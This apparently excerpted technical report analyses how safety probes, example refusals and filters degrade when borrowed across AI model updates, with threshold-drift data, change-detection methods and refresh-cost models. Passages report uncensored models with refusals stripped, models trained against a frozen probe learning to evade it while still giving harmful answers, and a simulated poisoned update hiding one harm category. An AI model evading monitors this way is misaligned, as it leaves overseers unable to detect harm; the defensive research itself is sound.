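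Shire and Kim trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then applied each probe and its threshold, unchanged, to a later version of the model. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion weights and repeated two of them on a second dataset, making 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

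| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged before | Harmful prompts flagged after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to first chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
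| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 differs from 15.12 / 1.01 because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data.) If a service receives 100,000 requests and 100 of them are attacks, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,100, while the number of attacks caught would rise from 40 to 79. Staff would quickly notice the extra false alarms. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts caught drops by half, without a rise in false alarms to alert staff.

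It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Eight of the ten large increases came from a first group of updates, nearly all of which went from a base model to a chat model. In this group, Shire and Kim also fed the chat models raw text without their usual formatting. Few companies would make such a change to a model with a working probe. In a second group of nine updates, which Shire and Kim selected by a rule fixed in advance, three thresholds failed, and for two of those the prompt format had changed along with the weights. Reading the activations at a different position in the prompt also changed which updates in this group failed. With a looser target of 5%, six of the 18 thresholds failed instead of eleven.

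Safety fine-tuning disturbed the threshold more than general fine-tuning did. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate in the worst layer of Mistral 7B was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on ordinary instructions. Shire and Kim think the safety training moved benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

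### How a small shift becomes a large error

A simple model shows why AUROC misses these failures. Suppose benign prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 2. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones. Now let an update add the same amount to every score:

| Amount added to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
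|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |

AUROC depends only on differences between harmful and benign scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The false-positive rate changes a lot because the threshold is far out in the tail of the benign scores, where a small shift puts many more of them above it. The row for +1.3 is close to what happened with Mistral 7B, where the probe went from flagging 1% of benign prompts to 15%, and from 40% of harmful prompts to 79%.

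A change in spread has a similar effect. If the benign mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the old threshold is only 1.55 standard deviations above the mean and flags 6% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and the spread together account for the errors. They made 63 comparisons, covering the nine updates of the second group at several layers. The mean and spread together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of comparisons, while the mean alone did so in 73%. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed, these figures were 77% for both together and 41% for the mean alone.

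### Checking and resetting the threshold

The same two numbers can warn a defender without any new labels. The defender keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, scores them with the updated model, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

estimated ratio = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀).

Here T is the threshold, Z is a standard normal variable, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 is now 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated rate of 6.4% and a ratio of 6.4. Shire and Kim raise an alarm when the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

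The estimated-rate check, tested on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, flagged 92% of the thresholds that had failed and cleared 90% of those that had not. A rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold did about as well as the estimate, flagging 94% of the failed thresholds and clearing 89% of the others, so a defender with a thousand stored prompts hardly needs the estimate.

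The defender can restore the false-positive rate simply by setting a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored benign prompts under the updated model. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this reset, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset does not guarantee the old detection rate. For Mistral 7B, the safeguard flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset.

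The stored prompts must be benign and out of an attacker's reach. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. An attacker who adds ten very high-scoring harmful prompts pushes the threshold above every benign prompt's score, and in this test the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Live traffic is a risky substitute even without an attacker. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, a method that adjusted the threshold to the traffic caught only 21% to 32% of them.

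Realignment, which had repaired every stale probe in Duan's test, often failed to restore the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim fitted the realignment map with ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients, the rate was more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 comparisons. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, this happened in 13 of 27. The two findings are compatible because Duan judged repairs by AUROC, not by the false-positive rate.

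One likely cause is that least squares predicts only the part of the old activations that the new ones determine, so the scores vary less. If the mapped scores have 81% of the original variance, their standard deviation is 0.9 times the original. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts then flags 0.5%, although the ranking barely changes. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a defender who realigns a probe should remeasure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold if the rate is off.

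### Noticing changes that nobody announces

All these checks depend on the defender knowing about the update. Tern rents its models, and providers do not always tell customers when they update one. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight publish release notes, but only two use them to flag changes that matter for safety. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation.

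Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in each reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and flagged only jumps far outside a model's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None were in OpenAI's 19 models. No provider confirmed any particular change, and some jumps may reflect new hardware or software. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per model per year. At that rate, Tern's four rented models would change about three times a year in total.

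Many services do not reveal token probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method that uses only the reply. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. When a model is set to always pick the most likely token, even a tiny change in its weights is enough to change which of the two it picks. The defender finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. The researchers found usable prompts for most of the 131 hosted models they tested.

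Both methods need few resources and are very sensitive, so they will also react to changes that don't affect safety. They cannot measure how much the meaning of a model's answers has changed. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) offers a way to do this, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). It extends the DKPS, a map of models built from their embedded answers, to several dates.

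The defender gives every model the same prompts on each date and averages the embedded answers as before. The defender now also measures the distances between averages from different dates, so Tern's twelve assistants on two dates would give 24 points on one map. Both dates need to share a map because a map can be rotated or flipped without changing any distance on it. With separate maps, a model could appear to move when its answers had stayed the same.

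A model's movement on the joint map includes chance variation in its answers, so Bridgeford and Helm use a permutation test. They pool the model's answers from both dates, then repeatedly reassign them to the two dates at random and recalculate the movement. If few of the random reassignments produce a movement as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

In a small example, each answer to one prompt is embedded as a single number. The three answers in June are 1, 2 and 3, and the three in December are 4, 5 and 6, so the average has moved by 3. There are 20 ways to split the six answers between the two months, and only two give a difference that large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With so few answers, even complete separation cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, which is one reason the method needs many answers per prompt.

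Bridgeford and Helm tried the test on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each simulation used the same language model with access to one politician's Twitter posts, so the weights stayed fixed while the retrieved text changed. Between 2018 and 2024, answers to questions about public health changed most in the two years after COVID-19 arrived. Answers about politics in general showed a weaker pattern, and answers about chocolate and sweets showed none. A defender who wants to detect a change in safety should therefore include safety-related requests, because a model's answers to these can change while its answers on unrelated topics stay the same.

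The test detects a change in answers without identifying its cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or new retrieved text. In simulations with the false alarm rate limited to 5%, it flagged 5% to 10% of models that had not changed. If Tern tested twelve assistants every month, it would get between 7 and 14 false alarms a year. A variant that splits the answers into two sets keeps the false alarm rate close to 5% but misses slightly more real changes.

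As a warning system, TDKPS also requires more queries than testing the safeguards directly. With 70 prompts and 25 answers to each, as many answers as Bridgeford and Helm used, Tern would need 21,000 queries for every date. Running 550 attacks on each assistant both with and without its assigned safeguard takes 13,200 queries and measures whether the safeguard still works.

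## Models that escape the transferred safeguard

Tern counts an assistant as an escape variant if the borrowed safeguard lowers its attack success rate (ASR) by less than 0.10. But an ASR of 0.04 can't fall by 0.10, so an assistant that starts there would count as an escape variant even though it hardly needs protection. Tern should also require that the ASR with the safeguard is still above some threshold, such as 0.10.

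### Distant, weak or escaped

The amended rule separates escape from two conditions that resemble it. Here are four of Tern's assistants, with invented distances:

| Assistant | Distance from its reference | ASR without safeguard | ASR with safeguard | Fall | Escape variant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | No |
| Second shop | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Second clinic | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
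| Third bank | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | No |

The insurance assistant is an outlier on the map, but the safeguard protects it well. The second shop assistant is close to its reference, yet the safeguard barely helps it. The second clinic assistant is the most dangerous of the four even with its safeguard on, but it was weak to begin with, and the safeguard removes more successful attacks from it than from any other. Tern needs either a stronger safeguard for it or a better model. The third bank assistant is distant and safe, like the three outlying models that Helm and colleagues found.

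Real models can also escape a close relative's safeguard, as GPT-4.1-nano did with the privacy protocol developed on GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-OSS-20B escaped transferred probes for some tasks but not others, so a model is an "escape variant" only with respect to a particular safeguard.

A new attack that gets past the safeguard can look like escape too. Tern can tell them apart by running the same attacks on the reference model. The attack is the likely cause if the safeguard now fails there as well, but if it fails only on the target, the target has escaped.

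With 550 attacks in each run, chance typically shifts the measured fall by up to about 0.03, which can put an assistant near the floor on the wrong side of it. Tern should therefore repeat the test for any assistant with a measured fall between roughly 0.07 and 0.13.

### Escape by accident and by selection

Influenza viruses escape immunity because it selects for variants that existing antibodies bind poorly. Those variants can infect more people, so they leave more descendants. The advantage of evading a vaccine grows with the number of people it protects.

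Most changes to AI models do not select for escape. A developer who retrains a model to write better code has probably never heard of Tern's example refusals and gains nothing by defeating them. If the new version escapes, it does so by accident, and there is no reason to expect more such accidents as a safeguard becomes more popular. But some people deliberately remove a model's refusals, and some training rewards a model for satisfying a detector, and both of these do select for escape.

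### Models without refusals

Anyone who downloads an open model can alter its weights so that it stops refusing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from an AI security company, counts 3,471 such original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 copies repackaged to run on ordinary computers. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

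Removing the originals from Hugging Face does little, because the copies are in other people's accounts and on other sites. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. A language model did the classifying and nobody checked it against human judgement, so all these figures are approximate.

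Other counts differ, partly because they define the models differently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of all downloads.

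Downloads are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, explains that automated systems inflate download counts by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one download.

An example refusal would probably do little for these models, since it works by making a model more inclined to refuse, but a probe might do better. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), removing refusals from a Llama model with 8 billion weights raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe trained on such a model still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.89, so the activations still contained the distinction even though the model no longer acted on it. However, a probe transferred from a reference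 model, rather than trained on the modified one, might not work.

Better reference models would not solve most of this problem. People who choose a model because it never refuses usually run it themselves and will not install anyone's safeguard. Such a model belongs to a defender's population only if the defender deploys it. This could happen when a hosting company runs models its customers upload, or when a careless team picks a derivative without reading its description.

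### Training against a detector

The same paper shows how training can teach a model to escape a probe. To make models safer, the researchers trained them to score lower on a probe that recognises harmful answers. When the probe stayed frozen, the models learned to evade it completely but still gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer. New probes trained afterwards could still recognise harmful answers, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on two models.

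A probe borrowed from a reference model stays fixed unless somebody refits it, so a target may escape the probe if the target's developer uses it in training. This could happen unintentionally. A team that trains several versions of a model and always keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms is also selecting for versions that the probe misses. A defender can reduce the risk by keeping at least one detector out of all training decisions.

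A careless evaluator could also make the opposite mistake with the models trained with updated probes. At most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and explained that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. A keyword judge would count the recipe as a successful attack, so a defender who relied on that judge might label a safe model an escape variant.

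### One failure, many models

When many models share a safeguard, one failure can expose them all. Suppose every safeguard has a 10% chance of failing within a year, and separate safeguards fail independently. For Tern's twelve assistants, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Average number of assistants exposed | Chance of at least one exposed | Chance of all twelve exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
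| One safeguard for all | 1.2 | 10% | 10% |
| Two safeguards, six assistants each | 1.2 | 19% | 1% |
| Twelve separate safeguards | 1.2 | 72% | almost 0% |

Sharing a safeguard leaves the average unchanged but makes the worst case far more likely. The worst case may matter more than the average, because a company can switch off one failed assistant and keep the other eleven running, but it has to close its service if all twelve fail. A shared safeguard is also a more valuable target, so attackers may work harder to defeat it, which would raise its chance of failure above 10%.

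But separate safeguards may each be worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss the related worry about everyone relying on one decision-making algorithm, and warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with single-crop farming. They show that using several algorithms has an informational advantage, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If twelve hastily tested safeguards each had a 20% chance of failing, Tern would have 2.4 exposed assistants on average instead of 1.2.

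How much worse the separate safeguards would be depends on how much effort they take to develop. Tern's budget of 43,560 queries lets it test all 220 candidate refusals on two references. Spread over twelve assistants, the same budget would cover only 36 candidates on each, so the best candidate for an assistant would have a 16% chance of being tested. This may not matter much when the safeguard consists of example refusals, because in the experiment on 82 models the optimised refusals did little or no better than blindly picked ones unless distance guided the matching. But dividing the effort by twelve could ruin a safeguard that needs months of expert work.

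The table also assumes independence, which is doubtful:

- Language models trained on the same teacher's outputs share more weaknesses. In a pool of eight, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that the average number of distinct attacks needed to break every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after such training.
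- Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that image classifiers hardened by the same kind of training share weaknesses.
- Breaking one defence can expose others of the same type, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found for image classifiers, programs that clean up images, and models that answer questions about images.
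- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of computer code in which combining programs from five different models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed.

Suppose half of the 10% risk comes from something that defeats both of Tern's safeguards at once, such as a new kind of attack that works against example refusals in general. The chance of losing all twelve assistants is then about 5%, compared with 10% with one safeguard and 1% with two independent ones.

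Using several dissimilar references should therefore reduce the risk somewhat, but only if their safeguards also differ. The 23 references in the experiment on 82 models yielded only 17 different refusals, so two distant references can end up with the same text. Tern should check for this and might use the second-best refusal for one of them. Combining two kinds of safeguard, such as an example refusal and a text filter, would probably reduce the risk more than using two examples from different references. Secrecy may also help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found that attackers of image classifiers do better when they correctly guess whether a model has a defence, and that a secret mixture of defences can help the defender.

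### Noticing an uncovered model early

The warning that takes the fewest queries, about 70, is a new model's distance from its nearest reference. Tern can measure this distance for its well-protected assistants and flag any new model beyond their range. This would flag the insurance assistant unnecessarily and miss the second shop assistant. It might also miss a derivative without refusals if the prompts are all harmless, because the derivative may answer those much as the original does, so the prompts should include some harmful requests.

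A defender who can read a model's activations can also check them for signs that someone has altered its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) classified all 14 of its models correctly this way, but it set the threshold using the same 14 models, so the method's accuracy on other models is unknown.

A small test of the safeguard itself is more reliable. Tern could run 100 attacks on each new model with and without the safeguard, for a total of 200 queries. If chance errors in the two runs are independent, the test would miss a model like the second shop assistant about 12% of the time and wrongly flag one like the insurance assistant about 1% of the time. With 550 attacks in each run, misses and false flags would both be rare. Tern must choose attacks that it did not use to develop the safeguard.

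With ten queries per undefended model, Helm and colleagues could identify the most susceptible quarter of their population fairly well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.84. A defender can use such tests to find the models that most need protection, but not to determine whether a borrowed safeguard protects them.

A small test can also miss a failure confined to one kind of harm. With 100 attacks spread over 11 categories, each category gets about nine. If the safeguard lowers the ASR by 0.25 in ten categories and does nothing in the eleventh, the average reduction is still 0.23.

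Someone who controls a model's update could exploit this. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who altered an update so that a probe would miss one category of harmful prompt. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the false-positive-rate check detected it. Testing the probe on held-out, labelled harmful prompts from all three categories revealed the change every time. Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the attack succeed, so it still needs to be tried against attacks designed to evade it.

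Such prompts are useful only while they stay private, because a developer who knows them can train a model to do well on those prompts specifically. This is a problem for Tern, which has to send its prompts to the companies whose models it rents. It could use a few at a time and replace them regularly. Even private prompts will miss any kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

### Repair, a new reference or a filter

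The first thing to try is a safeguard that Tern already has. Testing the other reference's example refusal on the second shop assistant takes only 550 queries, because the assistant's ASR without a safeguard is already known. When an update has spoiled a probe, Duan recommends realigning the activations first and retraining with labelled examples only if that fails, though the threshold still needs checking afterwards. If the developer trained the model against the probe, a newly trained probe is safer.

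If no existing safeguard works, Tern can use 21,780 queries to develop one on the assistant, which then becomes a new reference. This is more worthwhile when several escape variants are close together, since one safeguard may then protect them all. For a single, little-used assistant, switching to a different model may be easier.

A text filter runs outside the model, so it suits models without refusals and can cover an assistant while Tern works on a better solution. Nobody seems to have tested how well filters perform on models that have escaped other safeguards. A filter may misjudge an unusual model's answers, so Tern should check a sample of them by hand. If Tern uses only this filter on all twelve assistants, it will again depend on a single safeguard whose failure would expose them all.

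## When the references should be replaced

A company that has dealt with its current escape variants still has to decide when to look for new ones and what to do about them. It can take three actions, which are easy to confuse. Rechecking a safeguard means measuring whether it still works. Repairing it means fixing it while keeping the same reference. Replacing the reference means developing a safeguard on a different model and moving targets over to it. For Tern's example refusals, the costs are:

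| Action | What Tern does | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Runs 550 attacks on each of the twelve assistants, with and without its safeguard | 13,200 |
| Repair | Tests all 220 candidate refusals again on the same reference | 21,780 |
| Replace | Tests all 220 candidates on a new reference, then runs 550 attacks on each target that changes safeguard | 21,780, plus 550 per target |

Tern should recheck first, because the result shows whether to repair the safeguard or consider replacing the reference. If the safeguard now fails even on its own reference, the likely cause is new attacks, which a new reference would also face, so Tern should repair the safeguard. If it still works on the reference but fails on several targets, Tern should consider replacing the reference.

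Tern does not have to replace a reference just because its provider retires the model, since Tern can keep using the example refusal it developed on that model. But Tern can't test new candidates on a retired model, so it will have to choose a new reference the next time this safeguard needs repair.

### How quickly models come and go

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed fifteen active models with earliest possible retirement dates in 2027. Each date appears to be exactly one year after the model's release. If so, Anthropic released the fifteen models on twelve different days between February and November 2026, and released a new version of Claude Opus every 42 to 70 days.

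Retirements follow at a similar pace. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in its full name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and its five notices in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days.

OpenAI has recently given longer notice. On 1 October 2026, it announced that GPT-5.1 and two other models would close on 1 April 2027. Fine-tuned versions close on the same day as the model they derive from, so a reference and its closest targets can be lost together. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, o3 will have lasted about 20 months and GPT-4.1 about 21.

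A developer can also withdraw a model from one product long before another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* reports that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, more than a year before companies that rent the model lose access to it.

Customers often stop using a model before it is retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes declining usage of a group of models that the company began retiring in September 2025. A model's weight in the coverage score may therefore shrink long before its retirement date, and Tern can track this only in its own traffic.

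If Tern's four rented models each last 12 to 21 months, two to four will be retired each year. At the rate found in hosted models, Tern would also see about three suspected silent changes a year, for a total of five to seven events.

### A calendar for gradual loss

The simplest rule is to refresh at fixed intervals, by repairing the safeguard or replacing the reference. The best interval depends on how many resources a refresh takes and how quickly protection declines.

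Let C be the cost of one refresh and T the number of months between refreshes. Suppose that a refresh restores full protection, and that the monthly loss then grows by a each month. After t months Tern is losing at a rate of at per month, so the average over the whole interval is aT/2. Adding the cost of refreshing gives

average monthly cost = C/T + aT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −C/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

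T = √(2C/a).

With C = 12 and a = 6, both in thousands of dollars, the best interval is √4 = 2 months.

| Interval | Refreshing, per month | Average loss, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one is only 25% worse. A rough estimate of *a* is therefore good enough, because the best interval depends on the square root of *a*, and Tern could misjudge *a* by a factor of four without exceeding that 25%.

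To estimate a, Tern has to estimate how much each successful attack costs. Suppose it receives 10,000 attacks a month, coverage falls by 0.01 a month, and each additional success costs $60 in complaints and staff time. The loss then grows by 0.01 × 10,000 × $60 = $6,000 each month. A refresh cost of $12,000 might fit a safeguard that needs a few weeks of expert work. Example refusals are far cheaper. At the price Helm and colleagues paid, 21,780 queries cost about $15, and the formula gives an interval of about two days. For such a cheap safeguard, the time staff need to test and approve each change will set the interval.

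### What a development delay adds

A safeguard that takes L months to develop is already L months out of date when it goes into use. The loss then runs from aL at the start of the interval to a(L + T) at the end, so

average monthly cost = C/T + aT/2 + aL.

The best interval is still √(2C/a), because the new term does not depend on T. With a delay of three months, aL is 6 × 3 = 18, which raises the total from 12 to 30. Refreshing more often cannot reduce the new term, so Tern would have to develop safeguards faster or develop them for the population it expects three months ahead.

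Influenza experts use forecasts for this reason. Meijers and colleagues describe methods that predict up to a year ahead how common each group of strains will be.

A retirement notice gives a defender a partial forecast without any modelling. Anthropic's notices include a closing date and a recommended replacement, which many customers will probably adopt. With two months' notice and a three-month delay, a defender who starts work immediately is unprotected for one month instead of three. OpenAI's six months' notice would cover the whole delay.

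### Why sudden changes favour event triggers

The formula assumes that protection declines smoothly, but a new set of weights can suddenly ruin a safeguard. Suppose Tern's population has six events a year and one in three does real damage, causing a loss of 36 a month until Tern refreshes. Damaging events then come every six months on average, so over a long period the monthly loss grows at the same rate as before (36/6 = 6).

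If Tern refreshes every two months, it pays 6 a month for refreshing. The damage from each damaging event lasts one month on average before the next scheduled refresh, which adds 36/6 = 6 a month, for a total of 12. Two of every three refreshes fix nothing. If Tern instead rechecks after every event and refreshes only when it finds damage, it pays for one refresh every six months, or 2 a month. The rechecks cost about $9 each.

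This works only if Tern knows that something has changed. If every change were silent, Tern could recheck once a month. Damage would then last half a month on average, adding 3 a month. That would bring the total to 5, still less than half the total under the calendar.

Delay increases the total here too. If the new safeguard takes three months to develop, each damaging event adds 3 × 36 = 108, or an average of 18 a month, the same as with gradual loss. If the event is a retirement and Tern starts work two months in advance, the average falls to 6 a month.

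An event should normally lead to a recheck before any refresh, since many updates do no harm. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning by default, and using predictions of which probes will fail only to decide which to recheck first. A change in use does not require new attacks, because Tern can recalculate the coverage score with the new weights from results it already has.

### Waiting for a measured fall

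Tern could also refresh only when measured coverage has fallen by a set amount. This responds to actual losses in coverage, whatever their cause, but small falls are hard to distinguish from chance. With ten targets and 550 attacks in each run, chance typically shifts the difference between two coverage measurements by about 0.013. A trigger at 0.03 would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. If coverage falls by 0.01 a month, it takes about three months to reach this trigger.

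Tern should compare each measurement with the one taken just after the last refresh. If it compared each month only with the month before, a steady fall of 0.01 a month would rarely set off the trigger, however long it continued. Tern should also keep checking for individual escape variants, because coverage is an average and can hide them.

Companies that retrain ordinary prediction models face the same choice of triggers. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on seven datasets that change over time, for tasks such as predicting flight delays and identifying animals in photographs. Each rule's score was the cost of retraining plus the cost of wrong predictions. The table shows the results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. A cost of 1 is the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period.

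| Rule | Retrainings at a cost of 0.1 each | Total cost | Retrainings at a cost of 0.9 each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain at a fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Retrain when the data change | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Retrain when estimated performance drops too far | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecast performance and compare costs | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

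The rule that reacts to changes in the data does not account for the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often whether retraining was cheap or expensive. This was too often when retraining was expensive. The performance rule retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap, but over the full range of costs it still beat the fixed interval on six of the seven datasets, by 2% to 18%.

Regol and colleagues' forecasting rule had the lowest total cost on six of the seven. It predicts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform in future periods, then calls for retraining if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. It needs a record of earlier models and their performance, which a company that has just chosen its first references does not have.

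Sometimes it is best never to retrain. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule contains at most n − √(c/d) retrainings, where n is the number of periods, c is the cost of retraining and d is the most that training on data one period newer can change the error rate. With n = 12, c = 1.44 and d = 0.01, the limit is 12 − √144 = 0. These results concern ordinary prediction models, but the same trade-off applies to a safeguard that is expensive to redevelop and loses effectiveness slowly.

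### How quickly jailbreak detectors age

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a safeguard's performance declines as attacks change. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, an average rise of about 0.6 percentage points a month.

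Retraining the detector every week almost eliminated this decline. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. The retrained detector needed no new human labels, because it learned from its own predictions on each week's prompts. In the last month of data, retraining monthly did as well as retraining weekly.

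The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of labelled data. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector could flag 0.3% of harmless prompts.

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| The detector's own predictions | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

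The detector could go two months between retrainings with almost no loss in performance if it was retrained on correct labels. It needed retraining every week when its own predictions served as the labels, because after a longer gap it mislabelled too many of the new prompts for those labels to be useful. A defender can therefore refresh less often if people check the labels.

Weekly retraining did not prepare the detector for completely new kinds of attack. Against two automated methods absent from its data, it caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. A slower monitor caught 51% and 79%. It replaced the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checked whether the model answered those too. Piet and colleagues suggest using this monitor to alert analysts to new attacks, which would make it an event trigger.

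The speed of decline in this study is only a rough guide. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random from 76 prompts on one website, weighted by user votes, so the researchers' assumptions about how jailbreaks spread partly determined the drift. The prompts are also from 2023. Most importantly for choosing references, the protected model stayed the same, so the decline came entirely from changing prompts.

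No study seems to have measured how quickly a set of references loses coverage. Helm and colleagues tested their three references on a single snapshot of 82 models. A defender therefore has no published value of a for the formula and has to estimate one from repeated checks.

### Replacing some references and keeping the rest

When a refresh requires new references, choosing the whole set again can waste work. Suppose six models lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with references at 1 and 9. Three new models then appear at 30, 31 and 32.

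| References | New references | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 and 31 | 1 | 28 |
| 8 and 31 | 2 | 26 |

Choosing the references from scratch would replace both, but the second replacement reduces the total distance only from 28 to 26. A defender can avoid the second replacement by adding a penalty to the total distance for each new reference. Any penalty between 2 and 42 leads to exactly one replacement here. The penalty should be fairly high, because choosing a nearer reference added little protection in the test on 82 models.

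Tern can calculate this score for every possible pair, but larger populations need faster methods. Computer scientists study this problem as consistent clustering. They call the references "centres" and use "recourse" to mean the number of changes to the set. *Consistent k-Clustering* (Lattanzi and Vassilvitskii, 2017) studies populations that only grow. In its experiments, the number of changes grew roughly with the logarithm of the population's size, so each doubling added about the same number of changes.

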